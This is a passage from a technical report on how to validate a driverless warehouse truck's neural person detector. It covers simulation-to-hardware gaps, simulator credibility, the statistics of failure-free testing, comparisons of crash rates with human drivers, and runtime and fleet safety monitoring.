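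A safety engineer also needs to know how many tests that pass in simulation fail on hardware. *Mind the Gap!* estimated this from 2021 experiments with a one-sixteenth-scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy that the researchers matched as closely as they could to the car, its camera and its track.

Three steering networks each drove 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track. The researchers then disturbed the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 effects, such as noise, blur, snow and low contrast, at five strengths. They also added adversarial patterns, small changes to an image calculated to make a network steer the wrong way. In total, the car and its twin drove 642 laps, half of them physical.

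Each lap received a severity score based on whether the car left the track, how early, and whether it recovered. With the 19 ordinary effects, the scores matched in 58% of 285 pairs. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated one in 15%. Blur was a particular problem. With blurred images, one network failed 10 of 25 laps in simulation and 18 of 25 on the physical track.

With the adversarial patterns, by contrast, the simulated car did worse than the physical one in 16 of 36 pairs and scored the same in the other 20. One network failed 8 of 12 simulated laps and no physical ones, so all eight failures were false alarms. The researchers think noise in real images disrupts the carefully calculated patterns.

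The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, which is the most useful figure for the truck's makers. In 21 of those failures, the car left the track without recovering. The failure rate varied a lot between the three networks, at 16 of 37, 8 of 30 and 1 of 19. These results don't establish how often simulation gives false confidence in general, and the disturbances were deliberately harsh.

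The researchers trained each network twice, once on simulated images for the simulated car and once on real images for the physical car. The paired cars therefore ran different versions of the network, and some of the disagreement between them may come from the training. The truck's makers would want to run the same trained detector in simulation and on the physical truck.

The experiment suggested a way to choose physical tests. The researchers measured the network's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it and checking how much its output varied. If they had repeated on hardware only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty, they would have run 42 of the 86 physical tests and found 21 of the 25 failures. This is a sensible way to decide which tests to run first, but for a protective stop, the four missed failures are a strong reason not to skip the rest.

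### Which simulated part causes the gap

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the simulated parts with real ones one at a time. They ran the same driving software in four settings: pure simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and full reality. The vehicle was again a small model car, this time with obstacles on its track.

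One of the two driving systems tested was a neural network that steered using camera input and was trained on nearly 180,000 real images. The other used a depth sensor and conventional software to find obstacles and plan a path around them. The easy course had obstacles on straight stretches, and the hard course had one in a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room that wasn't in the network's training data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car off the road or in a collision.

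| System and course | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
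| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator made both errors with the camera network, giving only false alarms on the hard course and only false assurances of safety in the new room. A fixed safety margin can't correct a simulator that overestimates failures in one setting and underestimates them in another.

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, real wheels and brakes did not help the camera network as long as its images were simulated. The simulated images looked quite unlike the real ones, with a structural similarity of 0.21 for obstacles, where 1 means identical. With mixed reality, the similarity was 0.93 and the false alarms disappeared. In the new room, the simulator probably left out the visual differences that confused the network in reality.

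The simulated depth sensor was more accurate than the real one. When the researchers gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard course. So sensing errors that the simulation left out had caused the real car's four failures.

The samples are tiny, and some differences could be due to chance. If the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all four failures would still occur in the eight real runs about once in 26 times. The five false alarms on the hard course are much harder to explain by chance, with a probability of one in 252. The car was small and slow, and the researchers say their simulator's graphics may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial tools.

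Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row, but only the obstacles were virtual. In a test of a person detector, the virtual object would be the worker it has to find, and a rendered worker in a real aisle could be easier or harder to detect than a real one. The makers should therefore expect mixed reality to match real failures less closely than these results suggest, and should check the detector separately on images of real people.

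Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared movements without any perception involved. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% too small on left turns, but the error on right turns was only about 14%. They suspect that the simulator was calibrated on right turns. The simulated car also stopped about 12% too soon, a difference of 2 centimetres on a braking distance of 18. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup reproduced speed and steering far better, but its car stopped 5 centimetres too late. If the truck's simulator underestimated a braking distance of 1 metre by 12%, the error would be 12 centimetres, which is more than the 10 centimetres between the truck and the kneeling worker in the near miss.

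### Simulators that disagree with each other

A system's test verdict can also depend on the choice of simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested one pedestrian-detection system in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, using a search algorithm to look for dangerous scenarios. Every scenario at 20 metres per second or more produced safety violations in both simulators. Between 15 and 17 metres per second, Pro-SiVIC produced many violations, but the PreScan results were different. Below 10 metres per second, the search in PreScan found no critical scenarios. An engineer using only one of these simulators might have set a different speed limit from an engineer using only the other.

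*Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites an earlier study in which repeated runs of the same test in the same simulator often gave different results, enough to affect the conclusions of a search. Repeating each simulation and reporting the share of passes accounts for this variation, but it doesn't correct an error that is the same in every run.

One remedy is to use several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* combines their predictions, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that testers repeat any failure in a second simulator before they act on it. Repeating only the failures should reduce false alarms, but it does less to prevent false confidence because testers don't recheck the passes.

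Agreement between two simulators is also weaker evidence than it appears because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey, both can be wrong about reality. If neither models glare from a dock door, the truck will pass in both, much as two detectors trained on the same images can miss the same kneeling worker. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one simulator must be wrong. The truck's makers could search for scenarios in which the simulators give different results and test those on the track first.

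### How a simulator earns trust

The makers need to justify a degree of trust in a simulator's results for a stated purpose, which engineers call simulator credibility. TR 5469 bases credibility on four attributes: fitness for purpose, capability, correctness and accuracy. These can be applied, for example, to the truck's camera model, the software that turns a simulated hall into an image.

To show **fitness for purpose**, the makers state what they will use the model for and under which conditions. They might use it to test whether the detector finds a worker 1 to 6 metres away early enough for the truck to stop. The operational design domain is a lit indoor hall, so the model has to include glare from the dock door, partly hidden people and light levels down to 50 lux, but not rain or night.

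**Capability** covers which faults the tests can reveal and how much error the makers can tolerate. A camera model without lens dirt can't reveal failures caused by a dirty lens, so the makers record this limitation and test dirty lenses on a bench. They set the tolerance by its effect on stopping distance, not by how realistic the simulated images look. For example, they might accept that the detector finds a simulated worker up to two frames earlier than a real one. At full speed, two frames correspond to 20 centimetres of travel, so they add 20 centimetres to every simulated stopping distance.

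**Correctness** means that the software does what its equations say. In a simple camera model, the height of an object in pixels is

height in image = f × H / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and d is its distance. If f is 1,000, a person 1.8 metres tall should be 600 pixels high at 3 metres and 300 at 6 metres. If the model gives 500 at 3 metres, there is a bug, and the makers can find it without a real camera. They also change each input slightly, such as the light level, to check that the output doesn't jump for no reason.

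**Accuracy** requires real data. The makers could photograph people and dummies in 200 positions in a real hall, recreate each scene in the simulator and run the detector on both images. Suppose the results are:

| | Found in the real image | Missed in the real image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the simulated image | 172 | 10 |
| Missed in the simulated image | 10 | 8 |

The detector misses 18 people in each set, or 9%, so the overall miss rates match. But the individual results differ in 20 scenes, and in ten of those the detector finds the person in simulation but misses them in the photograph. If all ten involve reflective vests near the dock door, the camera model handles glare badly, and the makers shouldn't rely on simulated passes there. After they improve the model, they need new photographs for the next check, because they adjusted it to fit the old ones.

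TR 5469 mentions another kind of evidence for realistic rendering, that human observers can't tell simulated images from real ones. This isn't enough for a neural network. The 2026 survey cites research in which images that looked alike produced different responses inside a network. More detail doesn't always help either. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites work on robot navigation which suggests that cruder simulation can improve real-world performance. That finding is about how well robots perform after moving from simulation to reality, so it doesn't show that a cruder simulator gives more reliable test verdicts. It is still a reason to measure the benefit of extra detail before committing to it.

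A good camera model is only one part of the simulator. TR 5469 describes a sequence that starts with separate models of the sensors, the surroundings and the chassis. For the truck, the makers would next combine the chassis and the floor and compare stopping distances without the camera. They would also combine the camera and the hall, as in the 200 scenes. Finally, they would compare the complete simulated truck with the real one, with a dummy in the aisle. The delay of a tenth of a second between camera and detector might not appear until this last step, because it is part of neither the image nor the brakes.

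This evidence can also go out of date. If the makers retrain the detector, the camera model stays the same, but the new network may be affected by a rendering flaw that didn't affect the old one. Lambertenghi and colleagues would like methods that identify which comparisons a change affects, so that engineers can repeat only those. If the truck got a new detector, engineers would need to repeat the 200 scenes, but the brake measurements would still hold.

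### Tests that nobody can run in reality

Engineers need a simulator most for situations that are too dangerous or too rare to stage. They can't compare its results with reality in those situations, only in tests they could have run without it.

More of the truck's tests can be done physically than this objection suggests. The makers can't send a real worker into the path of a truck that may not stop, but they can use a dummy, as Fremont and colleagues did when their car hit one. The truck moves at no more than 2 metres per second, so they can stage most of its collisions at an acceptable cost. The objection is stronger for a car travelling at motorway speed among other vehicles.

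The makers can also test the parts of a dangerous situation separately. They can photograph a worker kneeling in front of a parked truck, brake the truck on an oily floor in an empty hall, and freeze the camera image in a bench test. The simulator then only has to combine measured results. This still assumes that the parts don't affect one another, and skidding on oil might shake the camera enough to blur the image. The makers should therefore write down what the simulator predicts for some combinations, then run those combinations with a dummy to check the predictions.

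How far simulated results can be trusted beyond the tested conditions depends on the part. If a braking model gives correct distances at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres per second, it will probably be close at 2.2, because the physics of braking is well understood. Neural networks have no comparable law, so a detector that handles simulated and real dust equally well may still react differently to simulated and real smoke. The 2026 survey lists how to extend evidence beyond the compared conditions as an open research problem.

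When the makers can't compare simulated results with reality, they can still act on a simulated failure, since they lose only time if the real truck wouldn't have failed. They shouldn't rely on a simulated pass. Even if the truck passes every simulated test in a smoke-filled hall, it is safer to connect it to the fire alarm and have it stop when the alarm goes off.

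## How much testing is enough

Suppose the truck has passed every test in the simulator, on the track and in the customer's hall. Whether that is enough depends on how often it is allowed to fail. Say the makers set a target of one dangerous failure per million operating hours, where a dangerous failure means the truck doesn't stop for a person in its path.

### Three divided by the target

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

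e^(−λT)

A truck exactly at the target would get through a million hours without a failure 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. The makers want a test so long that a truck at the target or worse would pass it at most 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

which is about 3 million hours, or 125 days of continuous running for 1,000 trucks. Engineers call this 95% confidence. It doesn't mean that the truck meets the target with a probability of 95%, only that a truck which misses the target would rarely pass.

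Many good trucks would fail the test too. A truck with a third of the target failure rate has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours. The makers can plan from the start to allow one failure, but the test then takes about 4.7 million hours. They can't switch to this plan after a failure, because a truck exactly at the target would then get a second chance, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* therefore rules out extending a failed test and requires a new one.

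IEC 61508 gives the following bands for safety functions that work continuously or respond to frequent demands:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to show the upper limit | Time for 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

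The truck's target is the upper limit of level 2, the level of the conventional forklift scanners described at the start. Engineers calculate a scanner's rate of random hardware failures from the known failure rates of its parts, and follow strict development rules to keep out design faults. The manufacturer therefore doesn't normally run the scanner for 3 million hours to show that it meets the target. No such calculation can predict how often a neural network will miss a person, so the makers have to measure it.

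### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to assess the injury rate. The paper concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate an acceptable death rate before release.

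Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about that far. Waymo says they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the pace the company reported earlier, more than 4 million miles a week, they almost certainly passed 275 million in July.

Waymo's mileage doesn't satisfy Kalra and Paddock's test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The miles also come from many software versions. They were driven in service with paying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

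The truck's makers face the same problem. If the truck only just meets its target, they should expect about three dangerous failures in 3 million hours, with workers in the aisles. They could limit the harm by starting with a few trucks and adding more as failure-free hours accumulate.

### Counting encounters instead of hours

Nearly all of those 3 million hours would be uneventful. Call an encounter dangerous if the truck will hit somebody unless the protective stop works, and suppose each truck has one per 100 hours. Then

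failures per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

10⁻⁶ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴

The truck meets its target if it fails in fewer than one dangerous encounter in 10,000, and the makers need about 30,000 failure-free encounters to show this. Trucks in service would take 3 million hours to meet that many. The makers still need the same amount of evidence, but they can skip the hours between encounters. A single computer that simulates each encounter in ten seconds could finish all 30,000 in 83 hours. A track crew that manages 25 runs a day would need more than three years.

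The shortcut depends on several things that hours of real operation would have accounted for. One is the encounter rate. If the makers counted 100 dangerous encounters in 10,000 hours, the true rate might be about a fifth higher. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that the risks of error in the two estimates add up. For 95% confidence overall, the makers could therefore aim for 97.5% in each. They would then need about 45,000 encounters instead of 30,000. The rate may also differ between warehouses or depend on the truck's behaviour. For instance, if the truck often stops for no reason, workers may get used to walking in front of it.

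The simulated encounters must also be a fair sample of the real ones. If one in 1,000 dangerous encounters involves a kneeling worker, and the truck always hits kneeling workers, it fails ten times as often as the target permits. A simulation without kneeling workers would still produce 30,000 passes. The simulation also lacks kinds of encounter that nobody has seen yet. If the earlier estimate of 0.5% also holds for dangerous encounters, the truck would miss the target if it failed in just one in 50 of these unseen kinds of encounter.

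In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) write the overall failure probability as the sum of the failure probabilities for each type of scenario, weighted by how often that type occurs in operation. The makers can therefore test rare types more heavily and correct for this afterwards, as in importance sampling, but only if they know the weights.

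Finally, the simulator's results have to match the real truck's. If the simulator passes one encounter in 10,000 that the real truck would fail, that error alone accounts for all the failures the target allows. In the model-car experiments described earlier, 29% of the tests that passed in simulation failed on hardware, although the researchers had chosen harsh disturbances. No published comparison of simulation with hardware comes near an error rate as low as one in 10,000.

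Finding faults is a separate aim and may call for a different choice of runs. Suppose one fault causes a failure in one of every 10,000 dangerous encounters, always in the same one of 20 scenario types, and the makers have 10,000 runs. If they sample from real usage, they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If they divide the runs equally among the types, they will almost certainly find the fault if the affected type makes up one encounter in 1,000, but they have only about a 10% chance if that type makes up half of all encounters. Zhao and colleagues use a similar argument to show that neither approach is always better.

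They also warn against judging progress by the number of faults found. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

### Starting from what the makers already know

Bayesian updating takes into account what the makers knew before the test, which the zero-failure bound ignores. The makers describe their initial uncertainty about the failure probability with a distribution, called the prior, and adjust it after each result. If they consider every value equally likely at first, they again need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to reach 95%. Unlike the 95% in the zero-failure bound, this figure is the probability that the truck meets its target, given the prior. A more optimistic prior requires fewer encounters. When a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and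 hardly anybody can justify a complete distribution.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief about the failure rate. The makers might be 90% confident that the truck fails in at most one dangerous encounter in a million. Many distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. If there are no failures, the worst case is that the truck either fails exactly once in a million encounters or just misses the target of one in 10,000. Each encounter without a failure slightly raises the odds that the lower rate is the true one. The makers start with odds of 9 to 1 and need 19 to 1, which takes about 7,500 encounters without a failure.

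If they start with 10% confidence instead of 90%, they need about 52,000, more than the simple bound requires. Initial confidence affects Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles in the same way. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

So the result depends mostly on where the 90% comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on the track record of similar systems verified in similar ways, especially simple safety subsystems without machine learning. An independent laser scanner has such a record, but a maker who relies only on a new person detector has little basis for 90%. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for Kalra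 and Paddock's approach.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic when a log records that a monitor failed but not how. For the truck, the log should distinguish a missed person from a needless stop. If the truck stopped and nobody was hurt, engineers may have to simulate what would have happened otherwise to tell whether the stop was needed.

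A single failure probability can also hide how little the makers know about some conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and lighting, and updates a separate estimate for each. If the truck's sensors give an 80% probability that the aisle is dark, a correct detection adds 0.8 of a success to the estimate for dark aisles and 0.2 to the estimate for bright ones. Thousands of encounters without a failure in bright aisles would therefore leave the estimate for dark aisles almost as uncertain as before. The evidence can come from shadow mode, in which the detector runs on the truck without controlling it. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, which won't be true if the makers divide by lighting when posture matters more.

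### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real runs are scarce and simulated ones are easy to produce, so the makers would like to use real runs to check or correct the simulated ones. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a check that requires 95% confidence that the failure rates in simulation and in reality differ by less than a chosen margin. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a margin of 2 percentage points, the confidence is only 83%, so the engineers improve the simulator. The improved simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and passes the check. A further 50,000 simulated runs put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

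That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios still leave an uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way, and more simulation can't reduce it.

The check also breaks down when failures are rare. A truck that fails in one dangerous encounter in 10,000 has a 95% chance of getting through 500 real ones without failing. A simulator in which the truck never fails would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator for rare failures must also rest on the quality of its physical models. They leave a Bayesian method for combining the two kinds of evidence to future work.

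The makers could correct the simulator's result as well as checking it. They would run the same scenes in both settings, measure the average difference, and add it to the result of a much larger simulation. This helps only if the individual results agree often enough. In the earlier example of 200 photographed scenes, the detector missed 9% of people in both settings, but the results differed in 20 scenes. The corrected miss rate would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, slightly worse than the 4.0 points from the photographs alone. If only two scenes had differed, one in each direction, the margin would fall to about 1.4 points. To reach that margin with photographs alone, the makers would need eight times as many. The method assumes that the 200 scenes are typical of operation, and it has the same difficulty with rare failures.

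### What a good average shows

After release, the makers can compare the trucks' accident rate with that of human drivers. The best-documented example is Waymo, whose cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the two rates are comparable.

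Driverless and human-driven vehicles may differ in exposure, meaning how much risk they face. Suppose driverless trucks and human-driven forklifts are equally safe, and both hit ten people per million hours in busy aisles and one in quiet ones. If the trucks spend 20% of their time in busy aisles and the forklifts 80%, the trucks will hit 66% fewer people per hour despite being no safer. Waymo reduces this problem by using crash data for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, because it lacks data on when people drive.

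The crashes being compared may also differ in severity, because Waymo must report even minor contacts, while many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. The company therefore compares crashes with a reported injury and assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

Vehicle age can also distort a comparison, because newer cars have better safety features. Waymo cites a study that checked this, in which the insurer Swiss Re collaborated with Waymo to analyze insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the human-driven vehicles explains little of the difference.

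Tesla compared crash rates much less carefully. Its executives claimed that cars using its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, were up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are less severe. This mismatch alone inflated the result by a factor of three, and Tesla could have used the airbag crashes in the federal data instead. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. It didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Because a human has to supervise the software, even a corrected rate would measure the software and the driver together.

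Even a fair overall comparison can obscure a weakness in one type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, so they don't show how many the software could have prevented.

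Suppose human forklift drivers hit 100 people a year, two of them kneeling, and driverless trucks doing the same work hit 18, all of them kneeling. The driverless trucks would hit 82% fewer people overall but nine times as many kneeling people. Their makers would have to fix that fault regardless of the overall accident rate, just as Waymo has recalled its software over specific faults despite its low crash rate.

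### Evidence after a software change

They would probably retrain the detector to fix it, and the old evidence would then apply only to the previous version of the truck. The introduction to TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines earlier verification, because it moves the system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Waymo's average has the same limitation. It pools all software releases, so a fault in the latest one might barely change it. The company assesses each release separately before using it on the road.

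Discarding all the old evidence would be wasteful, but reusing it requires an argument that the new version is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how many further miles the new version needs, depending on how certain the assessor is that it is no worse. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver, given the 90% prior confidence described above. If the assessor is completely certain, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

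The last figure is more than the old version originally needed. The 80% leaves open a worst case in which the old version was excellent and the new one isn't, and miles driven by the old version can't rule that out. The assessor also has no direct prior confidence in the new version, only a belief about how it compares with the old one. The makers would be better off with independent evidence that the new version meets its goal.

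A change in operating conditions raises a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider the same car with the same software in winter and then in summer. In their example, with 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving would add less and less evidence. They base the 90% on a lower share of adverse scenarios in summer, 9% instead of 14%. But a car could still do worse in summer if it handles rain well and low sun badly. They have not yet extended this version of the method to software changes.

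Like the brake measurements, the truck's encounter rate remains valid unless the new detector changes how the truck or the workers behave. The makers can also run the new detector on recordings of old encounters to quickly find people whom the old detector found but the new one misses. They still need closed-loop tests because replaying recordings is an open-loop test.

Evidence about an independent laser scanner also carries over, but only partly. If the new detector slows the truck less often, the scanner will have to stop the truck from full speed more often than it did in the old records.

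Frequent updates make the original target harder to demonstrate. In a month, 1,000 trucks running continuously collect about 720,000 hours, less than a quarter of the 3 million needed. If the makers retrain the detector every month, no version will be in service long enough to reach the zero-failure bound from its own hours.

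## Monitoring during operation

The trucks will go into service with some faults still undiscovered, so the makers have to keep checking them. Engineers use the word "monitoring" for two ways of doing this. A runtime monitor inside the truck detects, within a fraction of a second, that the person detector may be unreliable, and triggers a safe response such as a stop. In fleet monitoring, engineers collect and analyse data from all the trucks in use to learn, over days or months, whether their safety assumptions still hold.

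If steam fogs the lens while a worker is in the aisle, only a runtime monitor can help, because fleet data reaches engineers long after the truck has passed. But a runtime monitor works with the last few seconds of data from one truck, so it can't reveal a pattern. Suppose each truck stops within 10 centimetres of somebody once a year. The managers of a warehouse with five trucks would probably dismiss these stops as unimportant. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would produce almost three such stops a day, and engineers could discover that most of them involve kneeling workers.

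A runtime monitor also needs a safe response that still works when the AI component fails. Zheng and colleagues recommend a design called Simplex, a form of the non-AI backup described earlier, in which a verified controller takes over from the AI component. For the truck, that controller only has to brake. Even with an instant alarm, the truck can't stop in time if a worker steps out within its stopping distance.

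### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A runtime monitor can check whether conditions are outside the operational design domain, whether the input is unlike the training data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong on this input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn another sign that the images do include, because the training settings with the best overall score left that gap.

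**Operational design domain monitors** usually apply fixed rules to measured values. The truck could stop when a light sensor reads less than 50 lux, or when its position shows that it has left the hall. Engineers can verify these rules like any other conventional software. But the rules only cover conditions the truck can measure, and it may be unable to detect oil on the floor until it brakes. They also wouldn't stop the truck for a worker kneeling in a dry, well-lit aisle.

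**Out-of-distribution monitors** compare the input with the training data. The makers could record the range of brightness and contrast in the training images and trigger an alarm when a new image falls outside it. A fogged lens would probably set off this alarm, but a kneeling worker wouldn't, because one person hardly changes the brightness of the whole image. A monitor that compares the content of images might react to an unusual posture, but it is harder to build and may also react to a worker in a new orange uniform, even though the detector finds the worker easily.

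**Out-of-model-scope monitors** check for signs that the model is wrong, even when the input is familiar. For the truck, the simplest version would check whether detections are consistent over time. If the detector finds a worker in ten frames, loses them for three and then finds them again, it almost certainly missed them in those three. Other versions compare the network's internal values with those recorded during correct detections. Such a monitor is specific to one network, so the makers would have to check it again, and probably rebuild it, each time they retrain the detector.

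### Monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor of each kind on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They used a strict definition of error, which covered any image where the network missed the runway, put a box in the wrong place or drew the box too inaccurately.

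The operational design domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the permitted approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four simple properties of the image, including brightness and colour saturation. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values from near the network's output with those from correct detections in training. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 images.

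| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operational design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate was 17.7% among the accepted images, only slightly lower than the 20.2% among all images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective of the three, rejecting 11% of the images and catching 20% of the errors.

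Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Some of the rejections were intended, since an operational design domain monitor should reject an image from outside the domain even if the network gets it right. But an aircraft can't rely on runway detection that is lost in four images out of ten.

Two of the monitors were also tested on images with added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With moderate defocus blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor caught about one error in 17. That monitor depends on values from the same network that the noise was disrupting, which is a good reason to check the input first.

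The landing study treated each image separately. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) instead used short sequences of frames to monitor a detector that finds road users with a laser sensor. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also flagged 76% of the frames without one, compared with 82% for a single-frame version. When set to catch only half of the missed objects, it still flagged 24% of the frames with no missed object.

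*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that did better on photographs of people. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a separate, general-purpose vision model. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The detector still missed about one in six people in the accepted images, for which the monitor raised no alarm.

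### From false alarms to unnecessary stops

A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for the truck. In an eight-hour shift, its camera takes 576,000 images. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags only 1% of them, or 5,760. False alarms tend to come in runs, because glare from a dock door lasts for more than one frame. If a typical run lasts two seconds, or 40 frames, then

unnecessary stops per shift = 576,000 × 0.01 / 40 = 144

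At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the truck would stop unnecessarily every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If each stop takes 20 seconds, the truck would lose 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift. At a rate of 5%, it would lose four hours. To keep unnecessary stops down to one per shift, the monitor can flag no more than one good frame in 14,400.

The makers could require three flagged frames in a row before the truck stops. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this would cut them to about one every two shifts. But it would prevent almost none of the false alarms caused by glare that lasts for 40 frames, and waiting for two more frames would add 20 centimetres to the stopping distance whenever a stop is needed.

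It may work better for the truck to slow to 1 metre per second on an alarm and stop only if the alarm persists. This makes sense if the truck also has an independent laser scanner, which can stop the slower truck in a shorter distance. Without a second sensor, the truck would still hit the missed worker, though at a lower speed. The makers can't ignore the unnecessary stops either. Zimmermann and colleagues point to alarm fatigue, and a warehouse manager whose trucks stop 144 times a shift will soon want to switch the monitor off.

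### Safety indicators for the fleet

Fleet monitoring starts from the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the truck is acceptably safe for its stated use. The argument depends on assumptions, such as how often the truck meets people and how well its brakes work. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to turn such assumptions into safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to act.

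For a truck with both a camera and a scanner, some of the indicators might be:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Alarm threshold |
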